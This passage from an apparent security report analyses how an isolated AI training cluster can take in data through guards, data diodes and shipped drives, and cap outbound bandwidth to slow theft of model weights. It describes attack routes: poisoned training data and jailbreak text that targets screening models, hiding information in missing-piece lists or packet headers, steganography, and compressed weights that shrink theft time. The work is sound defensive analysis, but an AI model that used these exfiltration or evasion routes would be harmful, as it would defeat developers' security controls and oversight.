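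A new guard first goes through a laboratory assessment, where testers examine every feature, including those a particular customer does not plan to use. Owl Cyber Defense's *NCDSMO Certified XD Vision* describes the assessment as taking months and including penetration testing (simulated attacks). If the maker later changes the product, testers examine the changes. Rule sets have their own category of testing, which could slow a developer whose data formats change often.

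A product that passes can join the baseline, the office's list of approved guards. Owl Cyber Defense, for example, announced that its XD Vision video guard had passed while the guard was still waiting to be listed. The Defense Department requires a guard to be on the baseline before anyone connects it to the department's classified networks.

Each installation then needs its own approval. Officials first estimate the risk of the planned connection. After testers examine the installed system on site, the officials assess the actual risk. The site must renew its accreditation every year. Under the U.S. Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution Assessment and Authorization Policy* (2024), a senior official formally takes responsibility for operating the guard at an acceptable level of risk.

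Boeing's *HardwareWall cross-domain data protection* gives an average deployment time of 180 days for the company's guard. Adam estimates that developing a new guard takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars, and recommends buying or modifying an existing one where possible. An AI developer that wanted a 100 Gbps guard designed for training data would probably need at least two to five years.

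The Raise the Bar requirements can also affect speed. Owl Cyber Defense warned customers in *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* to expect effects on cost and performance, because the rules had led to more complex designs. A speed measured before a redesign may therefore be higher than the current version can reach.

Raise the Bar does not cover a private developer whose weights are not classified. The developer could follow the requirements voluntarily, but the NSA keeps its library of standards on government networks, and the Army's policy places the baseline list on a classified one. The developer would also need someone to act as the authorising official. For secure buildings, the SL5 draft gives a similar role to the company's chief security officer or a site security manager. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such private self-certification provides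 meaningful assurance.

### Stated speeds and present status

The table gives the speeds that makers state for their guards. Data Guard's speed comes from NATO's catalogue. The last column shows how long each guard would take to transfer Case A's 60 TB at its stated speed, although several of these products do not accept arbitrary files.

| Guard | Stated speed | Present status | Time for 60 TB |
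|---|---|---|---|
| Everfox High Speed Guard, file streaming | Over 9 Gbps | On the NCDSMO baseline; update tested in 2026 | 15 hours |
| Everfox High Speed Guard, drop box | 4 to 6.7 Gbps | As above | 20 to 33 hours |
| Everfox Data Guard, TCP streams | 8.5 Gbps | Approved for NATO RESTRICTED | 16 hours |
| Everfox Data Guard, files | 0.06 or 0.44 Gbps | As above | 100 or 12.5 days |
| Owl XD Bridge ST | Up to 10 Gbps | Passed laboratory assessment; validated by NCDSMO | 13 hours |
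| Owl XD Guardian XML | Up to 1 Gbps | Available to commercial buyers | 5.6 days |
| Boeing HardwareWall, commercial hardware | Up to 6.0 Gbps in tests | Boeing describes it as a Raise the Bar product | 22 hours |
| Boeing HardwareWall, tactical | Up to 800 Mbps in tests | Boeing claims Raise the Bar compliance | 6.9 days |
| infodas SDoT Security Gateway | None published | Approved for German, EU and NATO SECRET | Unknown |

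Owl Cyber Defense's undated product page, *XD Bridge ST*, confirms that the guard has passed the government's laboratory testing and that NCDSMO has validated it, but does not mention a place on the baseline. The company's May 2025 brochure is out of date on this point, as it still describes the testing as due in 2024. The guard handles structured and fixed-format data, such as XML and military messages. The brochure's 10 Gbps is the speed of the network connections, so the filters can deliver no more than that.

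Everfox's High Speed Guard has the clearest record. Its 2025 data sheet lists the guard on the baseline, and ExecutiveBiz's *Everfox Unveils Updated High Speed Guard to Advance Secure Data Sharing* reports that an updated version completed its latest round of testing in 2026. Federal agencies can now begin approving the updated version for their own sites.

The German company infodas makes a guard for classified networks in two versions. infodas' *SDoT Security Gateway* recommends the Express version for filtering structured data at high speed, but gives no speed figure. A certification document in the sec-certs archive describes how the filter checks security labels and validates structured data against a rule set. infodas lists a speed of up to 9.1 Gbps for its diode, but that figure does not apply to the guard.

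Private companies also can't buy some of these products. Owl Cyber Defense restricts its video guards to military and intelligence users in the US and its four closest intelligence partners. XD Guardian XML, the guard listed for commercial use in Owl's brochure, is rated at only 1 Gbps.

None of the stated speeds exceeds 10 Gbps. Boeing and Everfox describe ways to add capacity, and a developer could run several guards side by side, but each guard would need the same rules and the same approval.

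### What the SL5 draft asks of incoming data

The SL5 draft requires developers to screen all external data for poisoned training examples, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and other inputs crafted to mislead models.

The staging area that receives this data must be physically separate from the internal systems, and automated detectors screen everything in it. The requirement covers text, images, video, audio, code, structured data and anything else a model might read, including prompts and configuration files. Developers can set stricter thresholds for riskier material such as training data. Data that fails goes into quarantine, and people review what the detectors flag or cannot process.

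The draft allows sampling only in the human review, where reviewers need to examine just enough documents to check that the detectors work. At 1,000 tokens per document, Case A's corpus contains roughly 15 billion documents. If detectors wrongly flagged one in a thousand, reviewing all 15 million at a minute each would take 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 125 people. The developer could instead leave the unreviewed documents in quarantine and lose only 0.1% of its text, which would hardly affect a web corpus but might matter for a small, expensive dataset.

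Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that reliable detection of adversarial content "remains an open research problem". They consider the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers and require developers to fund research on better ones. They also ask developers to record which detector version screened which data, so that they can rescan it when detectors improve. Developers might then discover that a model has already trained on poisoned data.

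Computers in the staging area could spend weeks screening a dataset before it reaches the guard and record a hash of every approved file. The guard would only have to confirm that each arriving file matches an approved hash, which is the kind of fixed task that FPGAs perform at hundreds of gigabits per second. But anyone who took control of the staging computers could approve a malicious file, and the guard would let it through. A developer would have to protect those computers almost as carefully as the cluster.

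### The cost of screening 15 trillion tokens

The most thorough way to screen text automatically is to have a capable language model read all of it. To read Case A's 15 trillion tokens in one day, the model would have to process about 174 million tokens a second.

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reports a processing speed of 73,700 input tokens a second. It assigns that figure to a single H800 accelerator, but Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) assigns it to a server with eight of them. If the figure is per server, the job needs about 2,400 servers, or 19,000 accelerators. DeepSeek's whole service used at most 278 servers on the day it measured.

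The true number is probably higher, because the published speed includes cached tokens. When many prompts begin with the same text, a server can reuse its earlier processing of that text. That day, 56.3% of DeepSeek's input tokens came from this cache. A training corpus has little repeated text, especially after a developer has removed duplicates. If cached tokens required no computation and made up the same share of the 73,700, each server read only about 32,200 new tokens a second.

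The result of an independent test falls in between. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a reconstruction of DeepSeek's system on 12 servers with Nvidia H100 accelerators. Each server read 52,300 tokens a second from 2,000-token inputs.

| Basis | Tokens per second per server | Servers to finish in 1 day | Servers to finish in 90 days | Accelerator-hours |
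|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's published speed, cached tokens included | 73,700 | 2,400 | 26 | 450,000 |
| LMSYS's reconstruction | 52,300 | 3,300 | 37 | 640,000 |
| DeepSeek's speed without cached tokens | 32,200 | 5,400 | 60 | 1.0 million |

One pass over the corpus costs between $0.9 million and $2.1 million at $2 per accelerator-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed. Beam's pretraining took about 3.2 million accelerator-hours, and screening at this level would increase that by roughly a seventh to a third, though the chips may not be comparable. These speeds date from early 2025, and newer hardware should need fewer servers.

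The figures cover only reading. Writing a one-word verdict on each 1,000-token document would require about a dozen more servers at DeepSeek's published writing speed of 14,800 tokens a second. Writing 100 tokens of reasoning about each document would require roughly 1,200 more.

Screening the data over a longer period is the easiest way to reduce the number of servers. Over 90 days, even the most demanding case in the table requires only 60 servers, and the corpus takes up only 60 TB of staging storage while it waits. This does not help with urgent changes. Even at DeepSeek's published speed, screening the 4.8 trillion tokens in Reflection's late change to Beam's training data would take about 750 servers to finish in a day, or 18,000 to finish in an hour.

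If a smaller classifier needed a tenth of the compute per token, 240 servers could finish in a day. Developers already use automated classifiers on corpora of this size. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* describes a dataset of 15 trillion tokens and an educational subset selected by automated annotation. However, educational text is much easier to recognise than text that an attacker has disguised, and a small model may be easier to fool. A large model is also vulnerable, because the hostile text it reads may contain instructions aimed at it. A developer could use the small classifier on everything and the large model only on documents that look suspicious or come from less trusted sources.

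Sampling saves the most computing but protects least against a targeted attack. If an attacker plants 100 documents and the developer screens a random 1% of the corpus, the sample has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Even if the detector recognises it, about 99 others remain, and the developer has only a warning that something is wrong. Sampling would also not meet the SL5 draft's requirement for automated screening of all external data.

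Filtering data on the low side reduces the screening needed as well as the bandwidth. At DeepSeek's published speed, screening Beam's English and technical web pages in a day would take about 17,000 servers before Reflection's filtering and 1,500 after it. A developer that brings in the raw pages has to screen them all.

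## Running many one-way devices in parallel for inbound data

A developer whose diodes are too slow can install several side by side, all pointing into the cluster, and give each a share of the data. The number required is:

devices needed = required rate ÷ delivered throughput per device, rounded up, plus spares

The table applies the formula to Cases A, B and C, and its device counts exclude spares. Its slowest rate, 0.2 Gbps, is the file-transfer speed that ST Engineering states for the CyberTransporter 1280.

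| Delivered per device | Example | Case A (5.6 Gbps) | Case B (132 Gbps) | Case C (309 Gbps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 Gbps | 100 Gbps device at half speed | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 Gbps | 10 Gbps device at half speed | 2 | 27 | 62 |
| 0.2 Gbps | Slow file-transfer mode | 28 | 662 | 1,544 |

Half speed is an assumption, and the few published ratios vary widely. OPSWAT's *Cross-Domain Transfer (Data Diode)* gives a file-transfer rate of 500 Mbps for a diode with a gigabit licence, which is half the licensed speed. CyberSecTools lists the Sphyrna gateways at 80% of link speed, while ST Engineering's file ratings are 2% to 10% of link speed. The next table shows how the device counts change with this ratio.

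| Share of rated speed delivered | 100 Gbps devices, Case B | 100 Gbps devices, Case C | 10 Gbps devices, Case B | 10 Gbps devices, Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 4 | 17 | 39 |
| 50% | 3 | 7 | 27 | 62 |
| 25% | 6 | 13 | 53 | 124 |
| 10% | 14 | 31 | 133 | 309 |

A single 10 Gbps device can handle Case A if it delivers at least 56% of its rated throughput. If the developer allowed 30 days for Case B instead of a week, one device delivering 50 Gbps or seven delivering 5 Gbps each would be enough.

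Spares matter most when there are few devices. Three devices delivering 50 Gbps each would finish Case B in 6.2 days, but if one failed at the start, the other two would need 9.3 days. Losing one of 27 devices delivering 5 Gbps each would add only about six hours. A spare does not recover data left in a failed receiver. OPSWAT's diode can switch to a standby unit, but staff then have to resend any files left in the failed unit's buffer, and one minute of buffered data at 50 Gbps is 375 GB.

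### Splitting and rejoining a dataset

Engineers already split large transfers across several servers on ordinary networks. *Performance Evaluation of RED-ONION* (2026), a paper on a fast disk-to-disk transfer tool, describes how the transfer service Globus cuts one large file into chunks that several pairs of servers carry at once. These tools run over two-way links. Behind a diode, the sender has to supply in advance everything the receiver needs to check its own work, which the following procedure does:

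1. After screening the data, computers on the low side pack it into pieces of equal size.
2. A program calculates a SHA-256 checksum for each piece. SHA-256 is a standard function for which nobody knows how to construct two inputs with the same result.
3. The program writes a manifest, a list of every piece with its checksum, size and position in the dataset. The developer signs the manifest with a private cryptographic key.
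4. The low side sends the manifest over every link and divides the pieces among the links.
5. On the high side, a program verifies the signature, then compares each arriving piece with its entry and discards any piece that does not match.
6. The program puts the pieces in order and lists the ones that are missing.

The signature proves that the holder of the key approved the list, and the checksums prove that the pieces match it. Neither proves that the data is harmless; the screening in the first step has to establish that.

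A manifest also avoids some practical problems with file transfers. Livermore Computing warns that its one-way service changes spaces, hyphens and some other characters in file names to underscores, so scripts on the receiving side may overlook files. A receiver that identifies pieces by checksum does not depend on their names. OPSWAT's scanner could open a file that the diode is still writing, so it skips any file modified within a set time (the company suggests 30 seconds). With a manifest, the receiver can instead wait until the size and checksum match.

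The best piece size depends on how often transfers fail. In Story and den Besten's experiments, about 0.05% of 1-gigabit transfers failed at full speed without repair data. The table applies that rate to the 10 PB of Case B, assuming independent failures and 100 bytes per manifest entry.

| Piece size | Number of pieces | Manifest size | Pieces that fail | Data to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 MB (1 gigabit) | 80 million | 8 GB | 40,000 | 5 TB |
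| 1 GB | 10 million | 1 GB | 40,000 | 40 TB |
| 10 GB | 1 million | 100 MB | 39,000 | 390 TB |

The number of failed pieces hardly changes with piece size, but each failure loses more data when the pieces are larger. Small pieces use little extra bandwidth, since even the 8 GB manifest would cross a 5 Gbps link in 13 seconds. However, they give the servers more files to handle, which is slow on some gateways.

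The sender can divide the pieces equally in advance or give the next piece to whichever link is free. Equal shares can delay the transfer when the links differ in speed. If one of 27 links sent at 2.5 Gbps instead of 5, its share would take almost 14 days, twice as long as the others. The patent *Data Transfer System Including One-Way Datalink and Continuous Data Synchronization* covers a system with several diodes that chooses each file's path based on the existing load.

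Assigning data to links by load works only for delays that the low side can observe. A slow sending server builds up a queue, so other links can take over its work. A slow receiving server loses data without affecting the sender, so staff on the high side have to watch for it. They could lower that link's speed, but someone would have to carry the instruction across the boundary.

### Replacing missing pieces without a request

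Livermore Computing does not notify users when their files arrive over its one-way link. Its tape service, in which staff carry tapes between the two networks, emails users a confirmation on the unclassified side. OPSWAT advises customers to compare the inventories on both sides and to keep the source files in case they need to resend them.

The simplest automatic remedy is to send every piece twice. Extending FEC from packets to whole pieces needs less extra capacity. The sender calculates one or more repair pieces from each group of 27 pieces and sends every piece in the group over a different link. With three repair pieces, the receiver can rebuild the group after losing any three of its 30 pieces, so three entire links could fail without any data being lost.

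The table compares these methods for Case B with 1 GB pieces, using the same failure rate as before.

| Method | Extra data | Devices at 5 Gbps | Data pieces still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything sent once | None | 27 | 40,000 |
| 1 repair piece per 27 | 4% | 28 | 4,000 |
| 3 repair pieces per 27 | 11% | 30 | 8 |
| Everything sent twice | 100% | 53 | 160 |

Three repair pieces per group leave far fewer gaps than a full second copy and add about a ninth as much data. Real results would probably be worse, because failures are not fully independent. A fault in a switch or storage system that all the links share could destroy many pieces of the same group at once. Sending the repair pieces some hours after the originals would reduce this risk.

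Spare capacity can carry the repair data without extra devices. Three devices at 50 Gbps have 18 Gbps more than Case B needs, or 1.3 PB over the week, which is 13% of the dataset. The system in the patent uses quiet periods similarly. It sends new and changed files first, then switches temporarily to a low-priority queue of unchanged files, so a receiver that missed a file eventually gets another copy without requesting it.

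The developer could also leave the last gaps unfilled. Losing 8 GB from a 10 PB collection of web pages would not affect training, provided that each piece can be read without the others. If a compressed archive spans many pieces, one gap can make the rest unreadable. Software and model files must still arrive complete.

Staff can physically carry out a list of any gaps that do matter, but malicious code on the receiving server could hide a message in the list by choosing which pieces to report as missing. Leaking a terabyte of weights would take more than 6 million lists of 40,000 four-byte entries, but a single list could hold a password or an encryption key. Good repair settings reduce this risk because they leave fewer gaps to report, and a list of eight pieces can hide very little.

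### Cost, space and storage

The table uses an assumed price of $100,000 per device, regardless of speed, though some commercial diodes cost more. It compares the total cost of the devices with the cost of a cluster of 100,000 accelerators at an assumed $40,000 each, or $4 billion.

| Case and delivered rate | Devices | Total price | Share of cluster cost | Rack units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B at 50 Gbps | 3 | $0.3 million | 0.01% | 6 |
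| C at 50 Gbps | 7 | $0.7 million | 0.02% | 14 |
| B at 5 Gbps | 27 | $2.7 million | 0.07% | 27 |
| C at 5 Gbps | 62 | $6.2 million | 0.2% | 62 |
| B at 0.2 Gbps | 662 | $66 million | 1.7% | 662 |
| C at 0.2 Gbps | 1,544 | $154 million | 3.9% | 1,544 |

The price of the devices is therefore not much of an obstacle. The 100 Gbps devices may cost well over $100,000, but even at $1 million each, the seven for Case C would cost less than 0.2% of the cluster. Waiting for data is more expensive. At the $2 per accelerator-hour that DeepSeek assumed, 100,000 idle accelerators cost $200,000 an hour, so 13.5 idle hours would cost as much as the 27 devices for Case B.

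AWS (2024), in a paper on cross-domain systems in its cloud, warns of high integration and maintenance costs and extensive customisation for each deployment. These costs could make a few fast devices much cheaper to run than dozens of slow ones, even if both sets had the same total purchase price.

A standard rack holds 42 units. Owl Cyber Defense fits the sending and receiving servers of its 10 and 50 Gbps systems into one unit, and those of its 100 Gbps system into two. At one unit per device, the 62 devices for Case C would fill about a rack and a half. The slow file-transfer mode would need about 37 racks, which is another reason to buy faster hardware.

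Storage is more demanding. The cluster has to take in 16.5 gigabytes per second for a week in Case B, and 38.6 gigabytes per second for a month in Case C. If each receiving server writes a piece to its own disk, reads it back to check it and then copies it to the cluster's shared storage, the disks handle every byte several times. Each server's load is modest, since a 5 Gbps link brings in only 0.6 gigabytes per second, but the shared storage receives data from all the servers at once.

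Tests for ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, suggest that storage can keep up at a similar scale. Computer Weekly's *ITER builds global, high-speed data backbone for remote scientific participation* reports ten runs in 2025 between storage systems in France and California at close to the link's limit of 100 Gbps, about three-quarters of the rate in Case B. The transfers ran over ordinary two-way links, though, and ITER's software adjusts its network settings automatically, which is much harder over a one-way link because the receiver cannot reply.

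In Case B, if the shared storage accepted 15 gigabytes a second instead of 16.5, about 130 terabytes would pile up on the receiving servers every day. OPSWAT's diode silently drops new files once its disk buffer is full. The developer needs storage that is faster than the links by enough to cover the hours when other jobs are using it.

### Approval, exposed servers and shared flaws

US Department of Defense policy discourages large numbers of separate devices. *DoDI 8540.01* (2015) directs the department's agencies to use a shared enterprise cross-domain service where one can meet their needs. They may consider a separate point-to-point device only if no shared service can.

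A private AI developer that adopted the government's practice of approving each installation could treat all its diodes as one installation, with one design and one set of settings. Reviewers would then examine the design once and check each copy against it. Changes would still be slow. AWS warns that changing a cross-domain system's rules after approval can be cumbersome, and a developer with 62 devices would have to make every change 62 times.

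Guards add even more work. Boeing says customers can scale its HardwareWall by adding cloned systems at lower cost. At the 6 Gbps that Boeing measured, Case B would need 23 guards and Case C would need 52. If staff updated all but one of Case B's 23 guards, an attacker could try to send a malicious file through the outdated one.

Somebody also has to check the direction of every diode. One optical diode installed backwards would give an attacker who controlled the computers on both sides a 10 Gbps path for stealing the weights.

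Each link needs a receiving server on the high side that must process whatever arrives. If each server independently had a 1% chance of a serious configuration mistake (an illustrative figure), the chance of at least one such mistake would be 7% with 7 servers and 46% with 62. An attacker needs only one vulnerable server to get a foothold inside the cluster. Faster devices need fewer servers, which is a security advantage that their price does not reflect.

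If a separate computer checks each piece against the signed manifest before storing it, a compromised receiving server can withhold pieces but cannot insert altered ones. The server could still attack the checking computer, so that computer should accept only simple, fixed-format data from it.

Servers with identical software have identical flaws, so an attack that works against one works against all of them, and a bug that crashes one may stop the whole inbound flow. Buying from several makers solves only part of this problem. If half of the parallel devices come from another maker, a bug that crashes one product leaves the other half running, but an attacker can get in through a flaw in either product.

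Using two makers protects against intrusion only if the data has to pass through both products in series. Thiergart and colleagues apply this principle to the paired encryption devices on links between sites. The same arrangement for inbound diodes would double the count to 6 devices for Case B at 50 Gbps, or 54 at 5 Gbps. Thiergart and colleagues also ask developers to diversify their suppliers to remove single points of failure, and running devices from different makers in parallel would do this. A developer that wanted both kinds of protection would need several chains, each combining products from different makers.

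### Existing installations and cloud services

No operator appears to have published an account of dozens of diodes carrying one dataset in parallel. Everfox suggests adding diodes but cites no installation or measurement. Among the nearest examples, ST Engineering's largest 5000-series gateway has only two links. Owl Cyber Defense (2019) lists a US-approved configuration for sending files from unclassified to secret networks over eight channels, but all eight share one 2.5 Gbps link, so they separate different users' data without adding capacity.

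Livermore Computing's link into its classified supercomputers closely resembles the inbound path of an isolated AI cluster, but the service has a capacity of only 1 TB, one-sixtieth of Case A. Files typically arrive within 10 to 15 minutes. For very large one-time transfers, Livermore directs users to a tape service, which has a capacity of 3 TB and usually delivers within four hours. The laboratory serves many users with modest files, so these limits are weak evidence of what a purpose-built system could achieve, but the tape service shows that operators of such links still use physical media for bulk data.

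Cloud companies offer one-way transfer as a shared service, so customers would not have to manage the devices. AWS Diode moves data between cloud networks of different sensitivity, and AWS says customers need not worry about scaling it. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) describes how a US defence agency uses an AWS cross-domain service to move data between unclassified and classified software-development systems. Previously, staff often burned the data to CDs. Microsoft has a similar service that enforces one-way transfer in hardware and scales on demand, according to *Azure Data Transfer authorized for Azure Government Secret* (Foster, 2023).

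None of these accounts gives a speed or a maximum size, so they are not evidence that the services could handle a petabyte. The services also serve governments, and when AWS wrote its paper in 2020, companies could use AWS Diode only to supply the US government with data or services. An AI developer would need a cloud company to build a comparable service for it, and would have to trust that company to secure the boundary.

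Google Cloud publishes limits for an ordinary transfer service that does not cross security domains. The service supports individual transfers of hundreds of terabytes and up to a billion files, at several tens of gigabits per second. Google has not tested its performance beyond those sizes and recommends splitting larger datasets. Case B would require 20 transfers of 500 TB, each taking 22 hours at 50 Gbps, with at least three running at a time. Even with two-way links, a developer moving petabytes would have to run several transfers in parallel.

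### Shipping drives instead

The alternative to a network link is to fill encrypted drives on the low side and carry them in. The 10 PB of Case B fits on 500 drives of 20 TB. At 250 megabytes a second, a typical speed for a large hard drive, each drive takes 22 hours to fill. Microsoft has observed up to 430 megabytes a second from the disks it ships to cloud customers. If a 20 TB drive could match that speed, it would fill in 13 hours. Microsoft also warns that small files often transfer more slowly.

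With 500 drive bays at each end, the developer could spend one day filling the drives, one day moving them and one day reading them. That is an average of 309 Gbps, the same as in Case C. The developer could still meet Case B's one-week deadline with 100 bays at each end, by filling 100 drives a day for five days and sending each batch as soon as it was ready. The last batch would leave on the sixth day, and the cluster would finish reading it on the seventh.

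Case C would take 5,000 drives and about 180 bays at each end. To meet Case A's one-day deadline, the developer could spread the 60 TB over 30 drives. Each would hold 2 TB and take a little over two hours to fill, leaving most of the day for transport and reading.

AI developers have already moved training data on hand-carried drives. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each. The drives held 80 TB of spreadsheets, images and video for training a model on rented Nvidia chips. The engineers flew because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. A week later, Malaysia's government was verifying the reports, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

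Transferring 80 TB in two months would mean an average speed of only about 0.12 Gbps, so the alternative to the drives was a very slow connection. A single diode delivering 5 Gbps would have moved the same data in a day and a half. Huang and Lin also report that the company spent more than eight weeks preparing the datasets and adjusting the training program, because major changes would be difficult once the data had left China. A developer that relied on drives would also find it difficult to make urgent corrections to its training data, though a delivery within one city would take hours.

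Hard drives suit large, infrequent transfers better than continuous ones. SERDP-ESTCP, a US defence research programme, tested a low-cost diode for collecting energy data from buildings. Staff had often collected it by retrieving hard drives, which can cost thousands of dollars in travel and labour and leave the data up to six months old. A diode could provide a continuous stream for less than the price of one business trip, but the programme warned that some data-intensive projects could exceed its bandwidth.

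Encryption protects the data if somebody steals a drive in transit, but it does not protect the cluster from what is on the drive, so the developer still has to screen the data and check it against a signed manifest. A drive also contains its own small computer and can carry data out as easily as in. The safest practice is never to let a drive leave after it has connected to the high side. At an assumed $400 each, the 500 drives for Case B would cost $200,000, and the developer could reuse them as storage inside the cluster or destroy them.

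RAND's ban on USB ports inside an SL5 network means the drives would need a special reading station. The cloud companies' shipping services may not be much help, because they are designed to load data into the companies' own clouds. AWS also no longer offers Snowball Edge, a device it ships to customers for loading, to new customers, and suggests that they use its Data Transfer Terminal for physical transfers. A developer with an isolated cluster would probably have to set up its own service.

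### Traffic that needs a reply

More inbound bandwidth cannot support tasks that require sending requests out of the cluster. When a programmer inside the cluster installs a software package from the internet, the installer first requests a list of available versions from a public server. It then picks a version, downloads it, and requests any other packages it depends on. An inbound diode could carry the server's replies but not the installer's requests, so the installation would stop at the first step.

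A developer could add an outbound path and software that matches replies to questions, but each exchange would then pass through both paths and their inspections. Suppose each reply took 10 minutes to arrive, the faster end of Livermore's usual range. An AI agent that read 40 web pages, choosing each one based on the last, would wait almost seven hours for the replies alone. Adding devices would shorten the wait only if a queue was causing it. The questions would also give an attacker a way to send information out, for example by hiding it in the web addresses the agent requests.

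The developer can often avoid sending questions out by sending in everything that anyone might ask for. It can copy a whole package library to a server inside the boundary, where installers can query it as they would the public library. A library of 50 TB, an illustrative size, would take 22 hours to cross a link delivering 5 Gbps, and daily updates would be much smaller. Government agencies already deliver software one way, and both AWS Diode and Microsoft's service can transfer software to classified networks.

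The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues prohibits interactive coding environments in the weight enclaves, which would rule out interactive installation there even with a two-way link. A package mirror would therefore be most useful in the wider isolated network, though its contents would still need screening as external data.

The web is harder to copy. A Common Crawl archive can support research on pages that existed when the crawler visited them, and a developer could also send in a continuous feed of news and scientific papers. But the cluster would have only the pages that someone on the low side had chosen to collect. An agent working from an archive cannot log in to a website, submit a form, search a live database or test a program against another company's server, because the replies do not exist until the requests arrive and so cannot be sent in advance.

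## Outbound telemetry and the deliberate limit on bandwidth

Unlike extra inbound bandwidth, extra outbound bandwidth lets a thief remove the weights sooner, even through a diode.

A model with 1 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, occupies 1 TB. Case T, the telemetry of 100,000 accelerators, needs a 1.3 Gbps link, which would carry the whole model out in about 1.7 hours. To make the same transfer take a year, the developer would have to cap the link at about 254 kilobits per second (kbps), roughly 1/5,000 of what Case T needs.

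A cap of this kind works even if the attacker already controls every computer behind it. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over the network, whatever method they used. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt proposed upload limits for this purpose in 2024. The proposal relies on weights being much larger than the text a model writes for its users.

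### Choosing the cap

The cap on outbound bandwidth comes from the same formula as the inbound cases, but the volume is the size of the model weights and the time is the shortest period in which a thief could remove them all.

| Size of the weights | Cap if theft must take 30 days | Cap if theft must take 1 year | Cap if theft must take 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GB | 309 kbps | 25 kbps | 2.5 kbps |
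| 1 TB | 3.1 Mbps | 254 kbps | 25 kbps |
| 10 TB | 31 Mbps | 2.5 Mbps | 254 kbps |

How long the theft should take depends partly on how quickly the developer would notice it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a fixed chance of detection each day. At an illustrative 1% per day, a year-long theft has a 2.6% chance of finishing unnoticed, and a 30-day theft has a 74% chance.

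The cap has to cover all outbound links together. An attacker could send out the 1 TB model over four 254 kbps links in three months. Several enclaves that each hold a copy of the weights create the same problem, because an attacker with access to four of them could take a different quarter from each. The cap also has to include packet headers and repair data, since an attacker who controls the sending server can hide weights there.

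Commercial diodes are too fast to serve as the bandwidth cap. The slowest rating in the earlier survey, Owl Cyber Defense's 26 Mbps configuration, would let 1 TB out in three and a half days. A developer would need separate hardware that limits the rate, or an interface that physically cannot exceed the cap. A limit set in software would fail if an attacker took over the machine that applied it.

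RAND's 2024 allowance of 50 GB a month averages 154 kbps, which is a little stricter than the one-year cap for this model. However, a monthly total doesn't limit speed, so a thief on a fast link could take all 50 GB in seconds, before anyone could respond. A rate cap would spread the same theft over weeks.

### What control SC-7(10) requires

The SL5 draft puts its bandwidth cap in SC-7(10), a control from NIST's catalogue that requires an organisation to prevent information from leaving without permission and to test its defences at intervals it chooses. Thiergart and colleagues add a requirement for hardware that limits the rate of all traffic leaving a weight enclave. They want the limit to hold even when every other defence has failed and nobody has noticed the attempt to take data out. Organisations must also track their bandwidth use, watch for unusual traffic and look for steganography,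 the hiding of data inside other data.

Under the control, each organisation would set its own limit, based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects, to make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales". The control does not give a number, and the draft's appendix lists the specific thresholds among its open questions.

The control assumes that the protected models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If they are not, the draft requires alternative controls, but SC-7(10) does not specify them.

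At least one developer already uses a weaker form of this limit. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had put preliminary limits on the bandwidth leaving the environments that hold its model weights. It called the measure experimental and expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would probably be caught before finishing. Anthropic's limits rely on security systems to detect and block unusual traffic, while the SL5 cap is meant to work without detection. Anthropic also found that setting limits forced it to learn what data was leaving its systems. Any developer would have to do the same before choosing a threshold.

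### Small models, compressed weights and busy servers

A given bandwidth cap protects smaller models less, because they take less time to send out. At 254 kbps, a model with 30 billion parameters at one byte each would take 11 days. An enclave that holds models of several sizes therefore needs a cap suited to the smallest one worth protecting.

Compression has the same effect on large models. Brown and colleagues shrank the weights of a small model about 16-fold, to a little over one bit per parameter, with little loss of performance. They suggest that larger models might shrink to 0.1 bits per parameter. They infer this from how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, which is weaker evidence than a test of the model's abilities. The table applies these sizes to the 1-trillion-parameter model.

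| Storage per parameter | Size of the stolen copy | Time to leave at 254 kbps | Cap needed for 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1 TB | 1 year | 254 kbps |
| 1 bit | 125 GB | 46 days | 32 kbps |
| 0.1 bits | 12.5 GB | 4.6 days | 3.2 kbps |

A developer should therefore base the cap on the size of the smallest useful copy of a model, not the size of the stored files. Researchers may find ways to make smaller useful copies after the developer has built the enclave, so the limiting hardware should be easy to replace with something slower. At 0.1 bits per parameter, four copies of the model would fit within RAND's monthly allowance.

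The assumption can also fail because the outputs are too large. If each token takes 17 bits, the minimum needed to give every entry in a vocabulary of about 100,000 its own number, a 254 kbps link carries 14,900 tokens a second. One of DeepSeek's servers generates 14,800, so a single busy server could leave almost no room on the link for telemetry.

Developers can compress text much more than the weights. Rinberg and colleagues had the sender and receiver use the same language model to predict each word, so the sender had to transmit only what the predictions missed. This reduced text to about a tenth of its size without changing it. Having the model shorten the text before compressing it reduced it to about 3% of its original size. The link could serve about 10 such servers at the first ratio and about 33 at the second.

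In Rinberg and colleagues' most extreme method, a small model outside the boundary attempts a problem, asks the large model ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and revises its answer. The large model sends back 10 bits instead of thousands. However, much of the improvement came from the small model's extra attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the small model corrected 23% of the mistakes that the large model would have avoided when it had the large model's answers, and 19% when it answered its own questions. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, it did slightly better without the large model's help. The researchers did not test the method on open-ended work, which would include much of what an AI developer's staff do.

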